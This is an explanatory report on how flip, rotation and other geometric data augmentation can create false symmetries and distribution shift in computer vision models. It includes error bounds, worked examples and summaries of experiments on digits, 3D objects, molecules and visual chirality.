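# Distribution shift from geometric and mirror-image data augmentation in computer vision

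## What geometric augmentation does to a training set

Geometric augmentation means training a computer vision model on spatially transformed copies of its images, such as mirrored, rotated, cropped or rescaled ones. The model is usually a neural network, a function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an image's pixels into an output such as an object's name, an organ's outline or a steering angle. People supply the correct output, or label, for each training image, and training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to the labels. Transformed copies take almost no effort to make, and a copy's label usually follows from the original's.

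Adding mirrored copies with unchanged labels assumes that left and right don't affect the label. A network trained on every cat photograph and its mirror image, both labelled "cat", learns to treat left and right as irrelevant to cats. The assumption holds for cats but not for road scenes, where cars keep to one side, or chest scans, where the heart normally lies on the left. When the assumption fails, augmentation itself causes distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on.

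### What happens to the pixels

In this report, an image is W pixels wide and H pixels high, with columns x numbered from 0 at the left and rows y numbered from 0 at the top. Each transformation moves the pixel at (x, y) to a new position. "Flip" alone means a left-right mirror reflection, and "vertical flip" means a top-bottom one.

| Transformation | New position of the pixel at (x, y) | Effect on the picture |
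|---|---|---|
| Flip | (W − 1 − x, y) | Left and right change places |
| Vertical flip | (x, H − 1 − y) | Top and bottom change places |
| Rotation by θ about the point (p, r) | (p + (x − p) cos θ − (y − r) sin θ, r + (x − p) sin θ + (y − r) cos θ) | The upright direction tilts |
| Crop with its top-left corner at (u, v) | (x − u, y − v) | Objects move within the frame, and whatever lies outside the window disappears |
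| Rescaling by a factor s | (s·x, s·y) | Objects look larger or smaller |
| Perspective change with constants a to h | ((ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1), (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)) | The scene seems viewed from another angle, and parallel lines may converge |

A horizontal flip moves a car that fills columns 100 to 200 of a 640-pixel-wide image to columns 439 to 539. It also makes the number plate read backwards and puts the driver on the other side. A rotation within the image plane can't produce this mirroring because it preserves handedness. A picture of a right hand still shows a right hand at any angle, but a flip turns it into a left hand. A vertical flip also reverses handedness, since it is equivalent to a horizontal flip followed by a half-turn. Flips and quarter-turns only rearrange whole pixels, so a second transformation can undo them exactly, whereas a crop permanently discards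 the pixels outside it.

The orbit of an image is the image together with all its transformed copies. The orbit has two members for flips, four for quarter-turns, and infinitely many for rotations by any angle.

### The augmented objective

Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the label, averaged over the m images of the training set. Augmented training averages a second time, over random transformations:

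L(w) = (1/m) Σᵢ 𝔼 [ ℓ( f(T xᵢ), T′ yᵢ ) ]

Here f is the network with weights w, ℓ is the loss, xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th image and its label, T is a random transformation, and 𝔼 is the average over draws of T. T′ maps the original label to the label of the transformed image. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, analyse the case where the label never changes, and call the inner average the orbit-averaged loss. When the orbit is very large or infinite, software can't compute this average in full, so it uses a finite random sample of transformations to approximate it.

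For flips the inner average has just two terms. If F is the flip and q the flip probability, the chance that the software mirrors an image each time it uses it, the loss on one image is

(1 − q) ℓ( f(x), y ) + q ℓ( f(Fx), F′y ).

At the common setting q = 0.5, the two orientations have equal weight. In 100 passes through the training set, each image appears about 50 times in each orientation.

The rule T′ matters as much as T because it determines what the model learns. A cat remains a cat after a flip, so F′ leaves the label unchanged. A steering angle must change sign because a road that bends left bends right in the mirror image. An outline drawn around an organ must move with the pixels, and if the label also names the organ as the left kidney, the name must change to "right kidney".

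A function is invariant if its output stays the same when the input is transformed, f(Tx) = f(x). It is equivariant if its output changes in a matching, known way, f(Tx) = T′f(x). *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) treats invariance as the special case of equivariance in which T′ does nothing. The cat classifier should be invariant under a flip, and the steering model should be equivariant. Augmentation can train either property, but only with the right rule for the labels.

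Rotation can change an image's correct label. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a half-turn that keeps the original label gives the model an ordinary-looking 9 labeled "6". Researchers who study rotation with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, often leave out the digit 9 for this reason, as Duan and Montúfar did.

### Original, augmented and deployment data

Once the copies enter training, there are three distributions to distinguish. The original training distribution is the source of the collected images and their labels. Drawing an original image and applying a randomly drawn transformation gives a sample from the augmented distribution. The deployment distribution consists of the images the model receives in use, with their correct labels.

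Bouyahia and colleagues treat the augmented data as a new distribution. It matches the original only when the original data already have the symmetry, meaning that transforming every image leaves the collection statistically unchanged. Otherwise, augmentation shifts probability from some images to others and may produce images that could never occur in the original distribution. Their bound on a model's error includes a term for the difference between the two distributions. However, they measure performance on the original distribution, so their analysis does not cover a deployment distribution that differs from both.

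Whether an augmentation helps depends on the deployment distribution. Suppose a training set of upright digit scans is augmented with quarter-turns. If the deployed model reads forms that clerks scan in any orientation, the augmented data resemble the deployment data more closely than the original scans did. If every form arrives upright, three quarters of the training examples show orientations that will never occur, and the model can no longer use orientation to tell digits apart.

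A false symmetry is one that training imposes but the deployment distribution does not have. It can arise even when every copy is labeled correctly, because an image and its transformed copy can share a label without being equally likely. This is called distributional asymmetry, or visual chirality when the transformation is a flip. For example, a mirrored photograph of a shop front still shows a shop front, but real signs rarely have mirrored lettering.

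### Why practitioners use it, and what the software does by default

Augmentation is usually used because labelled images are scarce. A specialist may need a long time to outline a tumour in a scan, and flipping the scan and its outline produces a second example without more labelling. The added variety makes it harder for the network to memorise individual training images, which tends to improve results on new ones. However, the copies are not independent evidence, because a thousand scans and their mirror images still come from the same thousand patients. In the analysis by Bouyahia and colleagues, larger transformations make the model less dependent on particular training examples but move the augmented data further from the original data, and they expect moderate settings to strike the best balance.

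Much augmentation comes from software defaults. In torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch framework, users add a flip to the training pipeline themselves, but its probability is 0.5 unless they choose another value. Ultralytics object detectors have long applied horizontal flips with probability 0.5 and no vertical flips by default. nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining structures in medical scans, randomly mirrors training images along their spatial axes by default. New releases can change these defaults, so the augmentation applied depends on the configuration of the installed version.

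nnU-Net shows how a default of this kind escapes scrutiny. The program exists to adapt itself to each new dataset, and Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, divide its settings by how it chooses them. Properties of the dataset determine the network's layout, the size of the image patches and the number of patches per training step. Augmentation belongs with the "blueprint" settings, for which the designers considered one robust default sufficient. The same default therefore applies to a prostate, which has no left or right counterpart, and to scans in which the left and right kidneys carry separate labels, a case where mirroring can do measurable harm. Isensee and colleagues did test nnU-Net without any augmentation, as one of several variations on ten datasets, and found that the ranking of the variations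 changed from dataset to dataset. That comparison removed every kind of augmentation at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of mirroring.

### Learned invariance is approximate

Designers can also make a network ignore a transformation by building the symmetry into its architecture, typically by forcing groups of weights to share values (weight-tying). Transforming an input then never changes the output. Augmentation does not guarantee this, because it only trains the network to give consistent answers on the training images and does not constrain how the network produces them.

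The theoretical results most favourable to augmentation are for deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network that only multiplies the input by a series of matrices. Duan and Montúfar prove that training these networks on augmented data has the same best solution as building in the invariance, when the loss is squared error and every transformation of a finite group (such as the four quarter-turns) is applied to every image. In a test on 1,000 digit images, expanded to 4,000 by quarter-turns, the part of the weights that violated the symmetry first grew and then shrank towards zero. A network with the invariance built in needed only a quarter of the images and about a quarter of the weights to reach the same result.

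For networks in general, the guarantee is weaker. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) considers the set of all weight settings that make a network exactly equivariant. If training starts inside that set, augmentation keeps it there, and the network develops just as one with built-in equivariance would. But training that starts outside the set is not guaranteed to move toward it, and an ordinary network with random initial weights starts outside.

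A network trained with augmentation can learn something quite different from real invariance. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained small five-layer networks on digits in four orientations, again without the 9. The augmented network classified 94.0% of test images correctly, and the weight-tied one 94.6%. They then compared saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a decision, across the four orientations of the same digit. After they turned the maps back upright, the similarity was 1.00 for the weight-tied network and 0.17 for the augmented one. The augmented network had in effect learned a separate set of features for each orientation and attached them all to the same label.

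Features learned that way might not carry over to new kinds of image, and the evidence on this conflicts. Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The invariance learned through augmentation deteriorated rapidly, even when the blend contained only a little clothing, while the built-in invariance held. A third network, penalised during training for inconsistent outputs, also kept its invariance, but the penalty lowered its accuracy on the original rotated digits to 87.9%.

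Duan and Montúfar cite this finding and report a milder one. They trained two-layer networks with several kinds of nonlinearity on augmented digits, using squared-error loss, and measured how much the output varied across an orbit relative to its average. The variation did not rise significantly when they replaced the digits with random Gaussian noise, and they call the learned invariance "fairly robust". The invariance was better with 5,000 training images than with 1,000, and worse in networks with more hidden units. But stability on noise is weak evidence of stability on a new set of real objects, and the drift towards clothing is a closer analogue of moving a model to a new hospital or country. The two experiments also differ in depth, loss and measure, so neither refutes the other. Both used small networks on tiny grey images, and neither tested flips. The question remains open for photographs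 and large modern networks, where it would be unsafe to assume either that a useful invariance will survive a change of data or that a harmful one will fade.

### What changes inside the network

Testing a network's outputs cannot show whether it has discarded the geometry of an image or merely stopped using it in its answers. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) proposes a measurement that bears on this question. An image and a transformed copy are passed through a network, and the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces, are recorded. Canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique, then finds the best-matching patterns in the two sets of activations. The equivariance score is high if a linear mapping can recover one set from the other. The invariance score is high only if the matching patterns are also in the same places, so that no mapping is needed. Both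 scores range from about 0 to 1. This definition of equivariance is looser than the one given above because any linear mapping counts, even one not known in advance.

The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the small photographs in CIFAR-100, with and without augmentation by slight rotations, shifts and rescalings. Augmentation raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 in the deepest layers and the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41 in the deepest layer. Both scores rose, although one might have expected equivariance to fall as invariance increased. In a second network, which outlines objects in photographs, augmentation doubled the invariance score at the narrowest point, from about 0.09 to 0.18. In the layers that rebuild the full-size outline, it mainly strengthened equivariance (from 0.44 to 0.63 in one of them), which the task requires because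 an outline has to move with its object.

With this kind of augmentation, much of the geometric information can still be recovered from the network's deeper layers, since an invariance score of 0.41 is far from complete invariance. Lin and colleagues tested rotations of at most 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5% of the image and changes of scale of up to 10%. A flip rearranges the pixels much more, and their scores don't show how much a network trained on mirrored images still encodes about left and right.

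## How a false symmetry causes errors

A false symmetry can put wrong labels into a training set. It can also remove information the model would have used, even when every label is right. Yang and Yang (2025) warn of both problems in *IPF-RDA*, noting that augmentation may distort the part of an image that determines its class and may shift the training distribution so that results on unaugmented images get worse. Wrong labels are easier to analyse, because simple counting gives the smallest error any invariant model can reach.

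### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three cases. Let p(x) be the probability that image x occurs in use, f(x) its correct label, and gx its transformed copy. The label rule T′ assigns gx a label, which for an invariant model is the same as the label of x.

| Case | Condition, for an image x that occurs in use | A digit after a half-turn | A photograph after a flip |
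|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | gx also occurs, and the rule gives its true label | A 0 is still a 0 | A cat is still a cat |
| Incorrect | gx also occurs, but the rule gives a wrong label | A 6 becomes a 9 | A "keep left" arrow becomes a "keep right" arrow |
| Extrinsic | gx never occurs, so p(gx) = 0 | An upside-down 4 is not a digit anyone writes | The lettering on a shop front reads backwards |

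Each case describes one image under one transformation, so a single dataset usually contains a mixture of cases. Incorrect and extrinsic symmetries are both false symmetries. The extrinsic case is also the extreme form of distributional asymmetry, because the transformed copy is impossible, not just rarer than the original.

### The smallest possible error

An invariant classifier gives one answer to a whole orbit. If the images in the orbit have different correct labels, some of those answers must be wrong, and the classifier does best by choosing the label with the most probability behind it, the majority label. Wang and colleagues call the remaining probability the total dissent of the orbit:

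k(Gx) = min over labels y of Σ p(z) · 1[ f(z) ≠ y ], summed over the images z in the orbit Gx.

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. With continuous transformations, such as rotation by any angle, an integral replaces the sum. Adding up the total dissent of every orbit gives a lower bound on the error rate of any invariant classifier, and a sufficiently flexible one can reach this bound.

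Their smallest example has four images, x₀ to x₃, and one transformation that exchanges x₀ with x₁ and x₂ with x₃. The first pair have different labels and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. The second pair share a label and account for the remaining 0.3. An invariant classifier must give both images in a pair the same label. If it gives the first pair the label of x₀, it misclassifies x₁, which adds 0.4 to its error rate. If it chooses the label of x₁, it misclassifies x₀, which adds 0.3. The total dissent is the smaller of these, 0.3, because the classifier can label the second pair correctly. No invariant classifier can therefore have an error rate below 30% on this task.

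For flips, an orbit has at most two images, the original and its mirror image. Its total dissent is the smaller of their probabilities if their labels differ, and zero if the labels match. It is also zero in the extrinsic case, where one of the images never occurs and so can't add to the error.

A similar bound holds when a model predicts a number and is scored by squared error. The best invariant prediction is the probability-weighted average of the correct values over the orbit, and the unavoidable error is their variance. For example, suppose a left-hand bend needs a steering angle of −10° and its equally common mirror image needs +10°. A flip-invariant driving model minimizes its squared error by predicting 0° for both, which steers the car straight ahead.

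Reversing the sign of the steering angle when an image is flipped gives correct labels for bends, but not for every road scene. For example, a car in a particular country might need to steer 2° to the right on a wide, unmarked road. If the image of that road is perfectly symmetrical, it is identical to its mirror image, so a flip-equivariant model must output an angle that equals its own negative, which can only be 0°.

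Wang and colleagues compared these bounds with the accuracy of trained networks. On printed digits, they tested a network with built-in invariance to quarter-turns and mirror reflections. A half-turn makes a 6 look like a 9 and a 9 look like a 6, and each makes up a tenth of the digits, so the theory predicts accuracy of at most 90%. The network reached 92.5%, while an ordinary network reached 96.6%. Almost all the lost accuracy was on 6, where it fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and on 9, where it fell from 96.1% to 76.2%. The researchers suspect that the network exceeded the predicted limit because an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts.

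Handwritten digits contain more such clues, and the invariant network still classified 93.7% of the 6s in MNIST correctly. The largest loss on MNIST involved reflection. A vertical flip makes a handwritten 2 resemble a 5, and accuracy on 2s fell from 98.6% to 91.8%.

They also trained a simulated robot whose policy was equivariant under a flip, so that a mirrored scene produced a mirrored action. One task was to stack a triangle on a cube, where mirroring does no harm. The other was to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, where a mirrored action sends both objects the wrong way. If a fraction c of the tasks are stacking tasks, the equivariant policy's success rate can't exceed 0.5 + 0.5c. Its measured success rate stayed close to this limit as c varied, while an ordinary network's success rate stayed roughly constant.

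### Mirrored road signs: a worked example

The networks in those experiments had their symmetry built in. With augmentation, the damage also depends on the flip probability q. Suppose a classifier must distinguish a "keep left" road sign, whose arrow points left, from its exact mirror image, "keep right". In the original training set and in use, 60% of the signs are "keep left" and 40% are "keep right". The software flips each image with probability q and leaves its label unchanged.

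The augmented training set then contains these four kinds of example:

| Arrow in the image | Label | Share of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Left | "keep left" | 0.6(1 − q) |
| Left | "keep right" | 0.4q |
| Right | "keep right" | 0.4(1 − q) |
| Right | "keep left" | 0.6q |

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model's confidence in a label matches how often that label accompanies the image. With enough data and a flexible network, confidence in the correct label therefore approaches

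0.6(1 − q) / [0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q] for a left arrow, and

0.4(1 − q) / [0.4(1 − q) + 0.6q] for a right arrow.

| q | Confidence in the correct label, left arrow | Confidence in the correct label, right arrow | Decisions | Error on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Both correct | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.73 | Both correct | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.61 | Both correct | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Always "keep left" | 40% |
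| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.22 | Both wrong | 100% |

At q = 0.2 the classifier is less confident, but every decision is still correct, so its accuracy is unchanged. It gets right arrows wrong when 0.6q exceeds 0.4(1 − q), which happens once q passes 0.4. Beyond q = 0.6 it gets left arrows wrong as well.

By the same calculation, decisions for any mirror pair begin to fail when the flip probability q exceeds the share of the rarer sign. If the split is 90 to 10, a classifier trained with a flip probability just above 0.1 never predicts the rarer sign. The common default of 0.5 exceeds this threshold for every unequal pair.

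Research on label noise, or wrong training labels, uses a similar limit. According to *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026), learning is generally expected to succeed only when fewer than half the labels are wrong. The sign example obeys that limit if one counts the wrong labels separately for left and right arrows. At q = 0.4, the software has mislabelled only 40% of the arrows overall, but exactly half of the right arrows are labelled "keep left".

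An overall accuracy score can hide the failure. If the two signs make up 2% of the test data, misclassifying 40% of them lowers total accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, even though the model misreads every "keep right" sign. The error can also exceed the theoretical minimum if the model is used where the signs appear in different proportions, because the bound of Wang and colleagues assumes that training and use have the same distribution. In a country where the proportions were reversed, a model that had learned to always answer "keep left" would misread 60% of these signs.

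The effect may be smaller in real photographs. If a mirrored photograph contains backwards lettering, a network can learn to detect the flip and therefore the incorrect arrow label. An ordinary photograph, with its lettering the right way round, would then keep its correct label. The full 40% error applies when nothing else in the image reveals the flip.

### What flipping does to the distribution

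Flipping mixes the original distribution with its mirror image. If p(x, y) is the original probability of image x with label y, and F is the flip, the augmented probability is

p_q(x, y) = (1 − q) p(x, y) + q p(Fx, y).

The same equation holds with x and Fx exchanged, and solving the two together recovers the original:

p(x, y) = [ (1 − q) p_q(x, y) − q p_q(Fx, y) ] / (1 − 2q).

In the sign example at q = 0.2, left arrows labelled "keep left" make up 0.48 of the augmented pair, and right arrows with that label make up 0.12. The formula gives (0.8 × 0.48 − 0.2 × 0.12) / 0.6 = 0.6, the original share.

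At q = 0.5 the denominator is zero and recovery is impossible, because the augmented training set would be exactly the same if "keep left" arrows pointed right. Below 0.5 recovery works in principle, but it magnifies errors in the estimated probabilities by up to 1/(1 − 2q), which is about 1.7 at q = 0.2 and 10 at q = 0.45.

### Correct labels can still lose information

Swapping the labels "keep left" and "keep right" whenever the software flips an image removes all the wrong labels, so the model makes no errors on clear photographs at any q. But at q = 0.5 the two signs become equally common in training, which reduces accuracy on photographs too blurred to show the arrow. A model trained on the original images would guess "keep left" for these and be right 60% of the time. A model trained on the augmented images would rate both signs equally likely, and choosing between them at random is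 right only 50% of the time.

The loss can be larger when classification depends more heavily on an orientation cue. Wang and colleagues show this with four points in three-dimensional space. One such arrangement puts (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) in one class and (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1) in the other, so the sign of the third coordinate separates the classes. Reflecting that coordinate produces points that never occur in the data, so the symmetry is extrinsic and the total dissent is zero. But a classifier required to ignore the sign must rely on the first two coordinates, where each class occupies two opposite corners of a square and no straight line can separate them. A linear classifier then gets at most three of the four points right. A more flexible one could get all four right but would have to learn a harder rule.

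They found the same effect in the robot sorting task after colouring the two sides of the workspace with different sets of grey shades. A mirrored scene could then never occur, and the shades were enough to tell left from right. The flip-equivariant network still had to learn the pattern of shades, and it succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, analyse this kind of loss when a transformation never changes the correct answer. A bowl and a domed lampshade, for example, can have nearly the same shape and differ mainly in which way up they usually are. Rotating a bowl leaves its label correct, but a model trained on randomly rotated copies can no longer use the direction of the opening to tell bowls from lampshades. Lawrence and colleagues also treat 6 and 9 this way, as separate digits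 that look alike when rotated, whereas Wang's group counts them as an incorrect symmetry. The handwriting result gives some support to Lawrence and colleagues' view, since a classifier that ignored orientation could still distinguish most 6s from 9s.

The theoretical part of their paper uses linear regression, where exact formulas are available. Each input x is a list of d numbers, or features, and the correct output is

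y = xᵀβ + ε,

where β contains the true weights and ε is random noise with variance σ². No transformation changes xᵀβ, so the true answer is invariant. The inputs themselves may favour some orientations over others. Of the d independent directions in the feature space, d₀ are unaffected by any transformation. In this setting, training on all transformed copies is equivalent to discarding the other d − d₀ directions.

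When there are more training examples than features (n > d + 1) and the fit uses no regularisation, a penalty on large weights, the expected squared error on new inputs, beyond the noise itself, is

σ²d / (n − d − 1) without augmentation, and

σ²d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1) with it.

Because d₀ is smaller than d, augmentation always helps here, however asymmetric the inputs are. With 100 examples, 50 features and 25 invariant directions, it reduces the error from about 1.02σ² to 0.34σ². There was enough data to estimate the invariant directions directly, so the discarded directions could only have added noise.

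Test-time augmentation averages a model's outputs over several transformed copies of a test input. Lawrence and colleagues show that applying it to an ordinary fitted model can increase the error without limit when invariant and non-invariant features are strongly correlated.

The conclusion about training can reverse when there are more features than examples, which resembles the situation in large neural networks in some respects. Many different weights then fit the training data perfectly, including its noise, and the regression returns the smallest ones. To study orientation cues, Lawrence and colleagues assume that the inputs vary strongly in only d_c directions, each an equal mix of an invariant feature and a non-invariant one. They also assume more invariant directions (d₀) than examples (n), to separate the effect of asymmetry from augmentation's poor performance near d₀ = n, which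 can occur even on perfectly symmetric data.

If d_c is below n, then as the correlations become very strong, both methods are correct on average but augmentation has the larger variance. For large n and d, their derivation gives

variance = σ²a / (1 − a), with a = c + (1 − c)² / (r − c),

where c = d_c/n. The value of r is d/n without augmentation and d₀/n with it. In their simulation n was 100, d was 500, d₀ was 200 and d_c was 50. Putting these numbers into the formula gives 1.25σ² without augmentation and 2σ² with it. The simulation, averaged over 200 trials, also showed more error with augmentation when the correlations were strong.

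Augmentation does worse here because a model that fits its training data perfectly also fits the noise in that data. Fitting noise is harmless along directions in which new inputs barely vary, and augmentation reduces the number of these directions from 450 to 150. When d_c is larger than n, augmentation still does worse under some conditions, but not always.

### Rotation experiments on original and rotated test sets

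Lawrence and colleagues then trained neural networks with and without random rotation and tested them on data in its original orientation. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, represented here as 3D point clouds. Its objects already share a common alignment. MNIST digits were rotated in quarter-turns. The table gives the percentage classified correctly.

| Dataset | Training data | Original test set | Rotated test set |
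|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | Original | 78.1 | 16.9 |
| ModelNet40 | Randomly rotated | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| MNIST | Original | 98.8 | 40.7 |
| MNIST | Randomly rotated | 97.6 | 97.6 |

Training on rotated objects lowered accuracy on ModelNet40 by 16 points when the test objects kept their usual alignment, but raised it by more than 45 points when they didn't. A second type of network had a smaller drop on the original test set, from 84.5% to 76.8%. Anyone who tested only on objects from the same aligned collection would see only the loss.

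The accuracy loss on ModelNet40 probably comes from the invariance itself, not just from the difficulty of learning from rotated copies. A network of similar size with built-in rotation equivariance, which needed no rotated copies, scored only 60.1% on the original test set, though its different architecture makes the comparison inexact. On MNIST, averaging a network over the four quarter-turns gave 98.0%, which suggests that imperfect learning caused part of the smaller loss there.

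The molecular datasets also had strongly preferred orientations, but rotating the molecules during training usually did no harm on the original test set and often helped. On QM7b, a set of 7,211 small molecules, rotation reduced the error in predicting the dipole moment, a vector that describes how electric charge is distributed, from 0.100 to 0.052 atomic units. On the larger QM9 set, it reduced the error in the size of the dipole moment from 0.275 to 0.245 debye. Predictions of a few QM9 properties got slightly worse, including one vibrational energy, where the error rose from 0.0110 to 0.0121 electronvolts.

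Lawrence and colleagues argue that augmentation is harmful only if a preferred orientation also helps predict the answer. They found a clear link between orientation and answer in ModelNet40, but only a weak one for the QM9 properties they checked. The QM9 molecules' alignment probably came from the conventions of the software that generated their structures. When the researchers rotated each QM7b molecule so that its dipole moment lay along one axis, a network trained without augmentation outperformed an equivariant one, because the orientation now contained much of the information needed to predict the answer.

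Augmentation may also help with molecules because small groups of atoms appear in many orientations even when whole molecules are aligned. A network that learns to recognise such a group at any angle can reuse that knowledge elsewhere. The researchers found that these groups were less aligned than whole molecules, but say it is hard to establish that this causes the benefit.

None of these experiments tested flips, and ModelNet40 consists of three-dimensional shapes that can turn in any direction. The 16-point loss shows that augmentation can hurt performance even when the labels are correct, but it can't be used to estimate how much mirroring would hurt performance on photographs.

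### When an extrinsic symmetry helps

Augmentation can also improve results by producing images that never occur. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced the three cases that the 2023 paper extended. In one experiment, networks trained on pairs of images of three coloured ducks. All the ducks in the second image had turned by the same multiple of 45°, and the network had to predict the angle.

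When the camera is directly above the ducks, rotating the whole picture has the same effect as rotating the ducks. This isn't true from an oblique angle, where a rotated picture shows a view the camera could never take, and the symmetry is called extrinsic. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that adding rotated pictures to the training set made an ordinary network significantly more accurate on unrotated test pictures, and nearly as accurate as a network with rotation symmetry built in. The network with built-in symmetry also outperformed an ordinary one trained without rotated pictures, especially when training data were scarce. The improvement held for every change to the images that made the symmetry extrinsic.

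A further version of the task reversed the sign of the correct angle whenever the yellow duck stood to the left of the orange one. Rotating a picture could now change which duck was on the left, and therefore the correct answer, so the symmetry was incorrect. An invariant network's accuracy can't exceed 62.5% on this task. Changing the sign doesn't affect turns of 0° and 180°, which make up a quarter of the cases. In the other three quarters, half the labels in each orbit disagree with the rest, so the network can get at most half of them right. The maximum accuracy is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Adding rotated pictures lowered the ordinary network's accuracy in this version.

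The same kind of symmetry helps in the duck example and harms in the robot's grey workspace. A tilted picture of ducks is unrealistic, but it resembles a real change in the scene, and the rotation between the two images stays the same. Mirroring the workspace removes the difference between left and right, which the robot needed to sort the objects. Wang and colleagues (2023) leave a general theory of when extrinsic symmetry helps or harms to future work, so the practical test for a new task is to train with and without the augmentation and compare performance on images like those the model will be used on.

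## Measuring how far images differ from their transformed copies

A flip classifier is a network trained to tell original photographs from mirrored ones. If it can learn to do this, the two collections must differ, and its accuracy gives an idea of how much. *Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced the flip classifier as a way to measure the asymmetry of a whole collection of photographs. This method needs only unlabelled images and takes less work than training a task model with and without an augmentation, which requires labelled images and two full training runs.

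A collection of images can be nearly symmetric even when the objects in it are not. A right hand differs from its mirror image, but left and right hands are about equally common, so a collection of hand photographs looks much the same after flipping. If the hands are holding pencils, flipping changes the collection noticeably, because most people are right-handed. Conversely, a car body is nearly symmetrical, but a catalogue that shows every car from its left side changes noticeably when mirrored.

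### How the flip classifier works

Lin and colleagues mirror photographs that they assume nobody has flipped, then label the originals 1 and the mirrored copies 0, so the labels require no human work. If some photographs were already mirrored, as phone selfies sometimes are, their labels are wrong, which tends to lower the measured accuracy.

The network is the image classifier ResNet-50, modified slightly to accept images of any size. It trains on batches, small groups of images processed before each weight update. Lin and colleagues found that putting each original and its mirror image in the same batch improved accuracy significantly. A likely reason is that the two images differ only in orientation, so the network can't use their content to tell them apart.

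They then measure accuracy on photographs that the network hasn't seen, where guessing would give 50%. The best possible accuracy depends on how unequal the members of each mirror pair are. If p(x) is the probability of image x in the original collection and Fx is its mirror image, an ideal classifier calls x an original whenever p(x) is larger than p(Fx). Its accuracy is

A = Σ max( p(x), p(Fx) ), with one term for each mirror pair.

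An image identical to its own mirror image contributes half its probability, because the classifier can only guess. In the earlier road-sign example, where 60% of arrows pointed left and 40% pointed right, A is 60%.

A trained network may fall short of this ideal. Accuracy clearly above 50% on new images is good evidence of asymmetry, but accuracy near 50% could also mean that the network was too weak or had too little data.

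Lin and colleagues used class activation maps, a kind of heatmap, to find which details reveal that an image has been mirrored. The last convolutional layer of their network divides a 512-pixel-wide image into a 16-by-16 grid and produces 2,048 numbers for each cell. The heatmap combines these numbers with the weights of the network's final layer to show how much each cell contributed to the correct answer. The researchers took the cell that contributed most in each image and used k-means to sort these cells into 500 clusters based on their 2,048 numbers. Each cluster groups images in which the network relied on similar details, such as wristwatches.

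### Cues in photographs of people

The main experiment used 700,000 photographs of people from Instagram, 5,000 of which served as the test set. The network had already been trained to recognise objects using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one version, the researchers shrank every photograph to 512 by 512 pixels. In another, they cut a random window of that size from each photograph, in both training and testing. They repeated the second version after using a text detector to remove photographs containing writing. They then tested all the networks on general photographs from Flickr without further training.

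| Instagram training photographs | Preparation | Accuracy on Instagram | Accuracy on Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Resized | 92% | 57% |
| All | Randomly cropped | 80% | 59% |
| Without text | Randomly cropped | 74% | 55% |

The network trained without text was also tested on text-free Instagram images. It scored 74%, so writing accounts for only part of the asymmetry, although it was the strongest cue that the heatmaps revealed. Lin and colleagues suggested that networks could learn to find text by predicting flips, with no human labels. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Text Recognition* (2024), Penarrubia and colleagues applied a related idea to handwriting. They first trained networks to predict whether a text image had been flipped horizontally, vertically, both ways or not at all. They found that these networks then learned to read handwriting better than networks first trained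 on the usual task of predicting rotations.

The clusters from text-free photographs included shirt collars, which tend to button on a consistent side, and watches, which people usually wear on the left wrist. Others contained shirt pockets and phones in mirror selfies. One cluster contained faces, where the researchers saw no obvious difference between left and right.

They studied faces separately with FFHQ, a set of 70,000 high-quality portraits, and reached 81% accuracy. The software that collected these portraits might have favoured faces turned in one direction, so they also tested the network on Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older and independent collection. Accuracy there was 60%, which is still above chance but much closer to it. The enlarged, low-resolution pictures in this collection may explain some of the drop.

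The heatmaps suggested two facial cues, hair parting and gaze. In a sample that the researchers inspected by hand, people parted their hair from left to right about twice as often as from right to left. Using software that locates the pupils, the researchers also found that more than two thirds of the people looked more towards the left. They offer handedness and a dominant eye as possible causes, but call these preliminary hypotheses. A third cluster, around beards, remained unexplained.

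The drop on Flickr limits how far the Instagram figures generalize to other photographs. Every Instagram picture contained people, whereas the Flickr set also included landscapes and close-ups, which may have fewer cues. A flip classifier trained on Flickr might have learned other cues. The score therefore applies to a particular collection, and a developer working with dashcam footage has to measure it on that footage.

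### Traces left by cameras and JPEG files

The 92% for resized photographs is also misleading because the network had detected traces of how cameras and software process pictures. The heatmaps often highlighted the edges and corners of the image, where there was nothing of interest.

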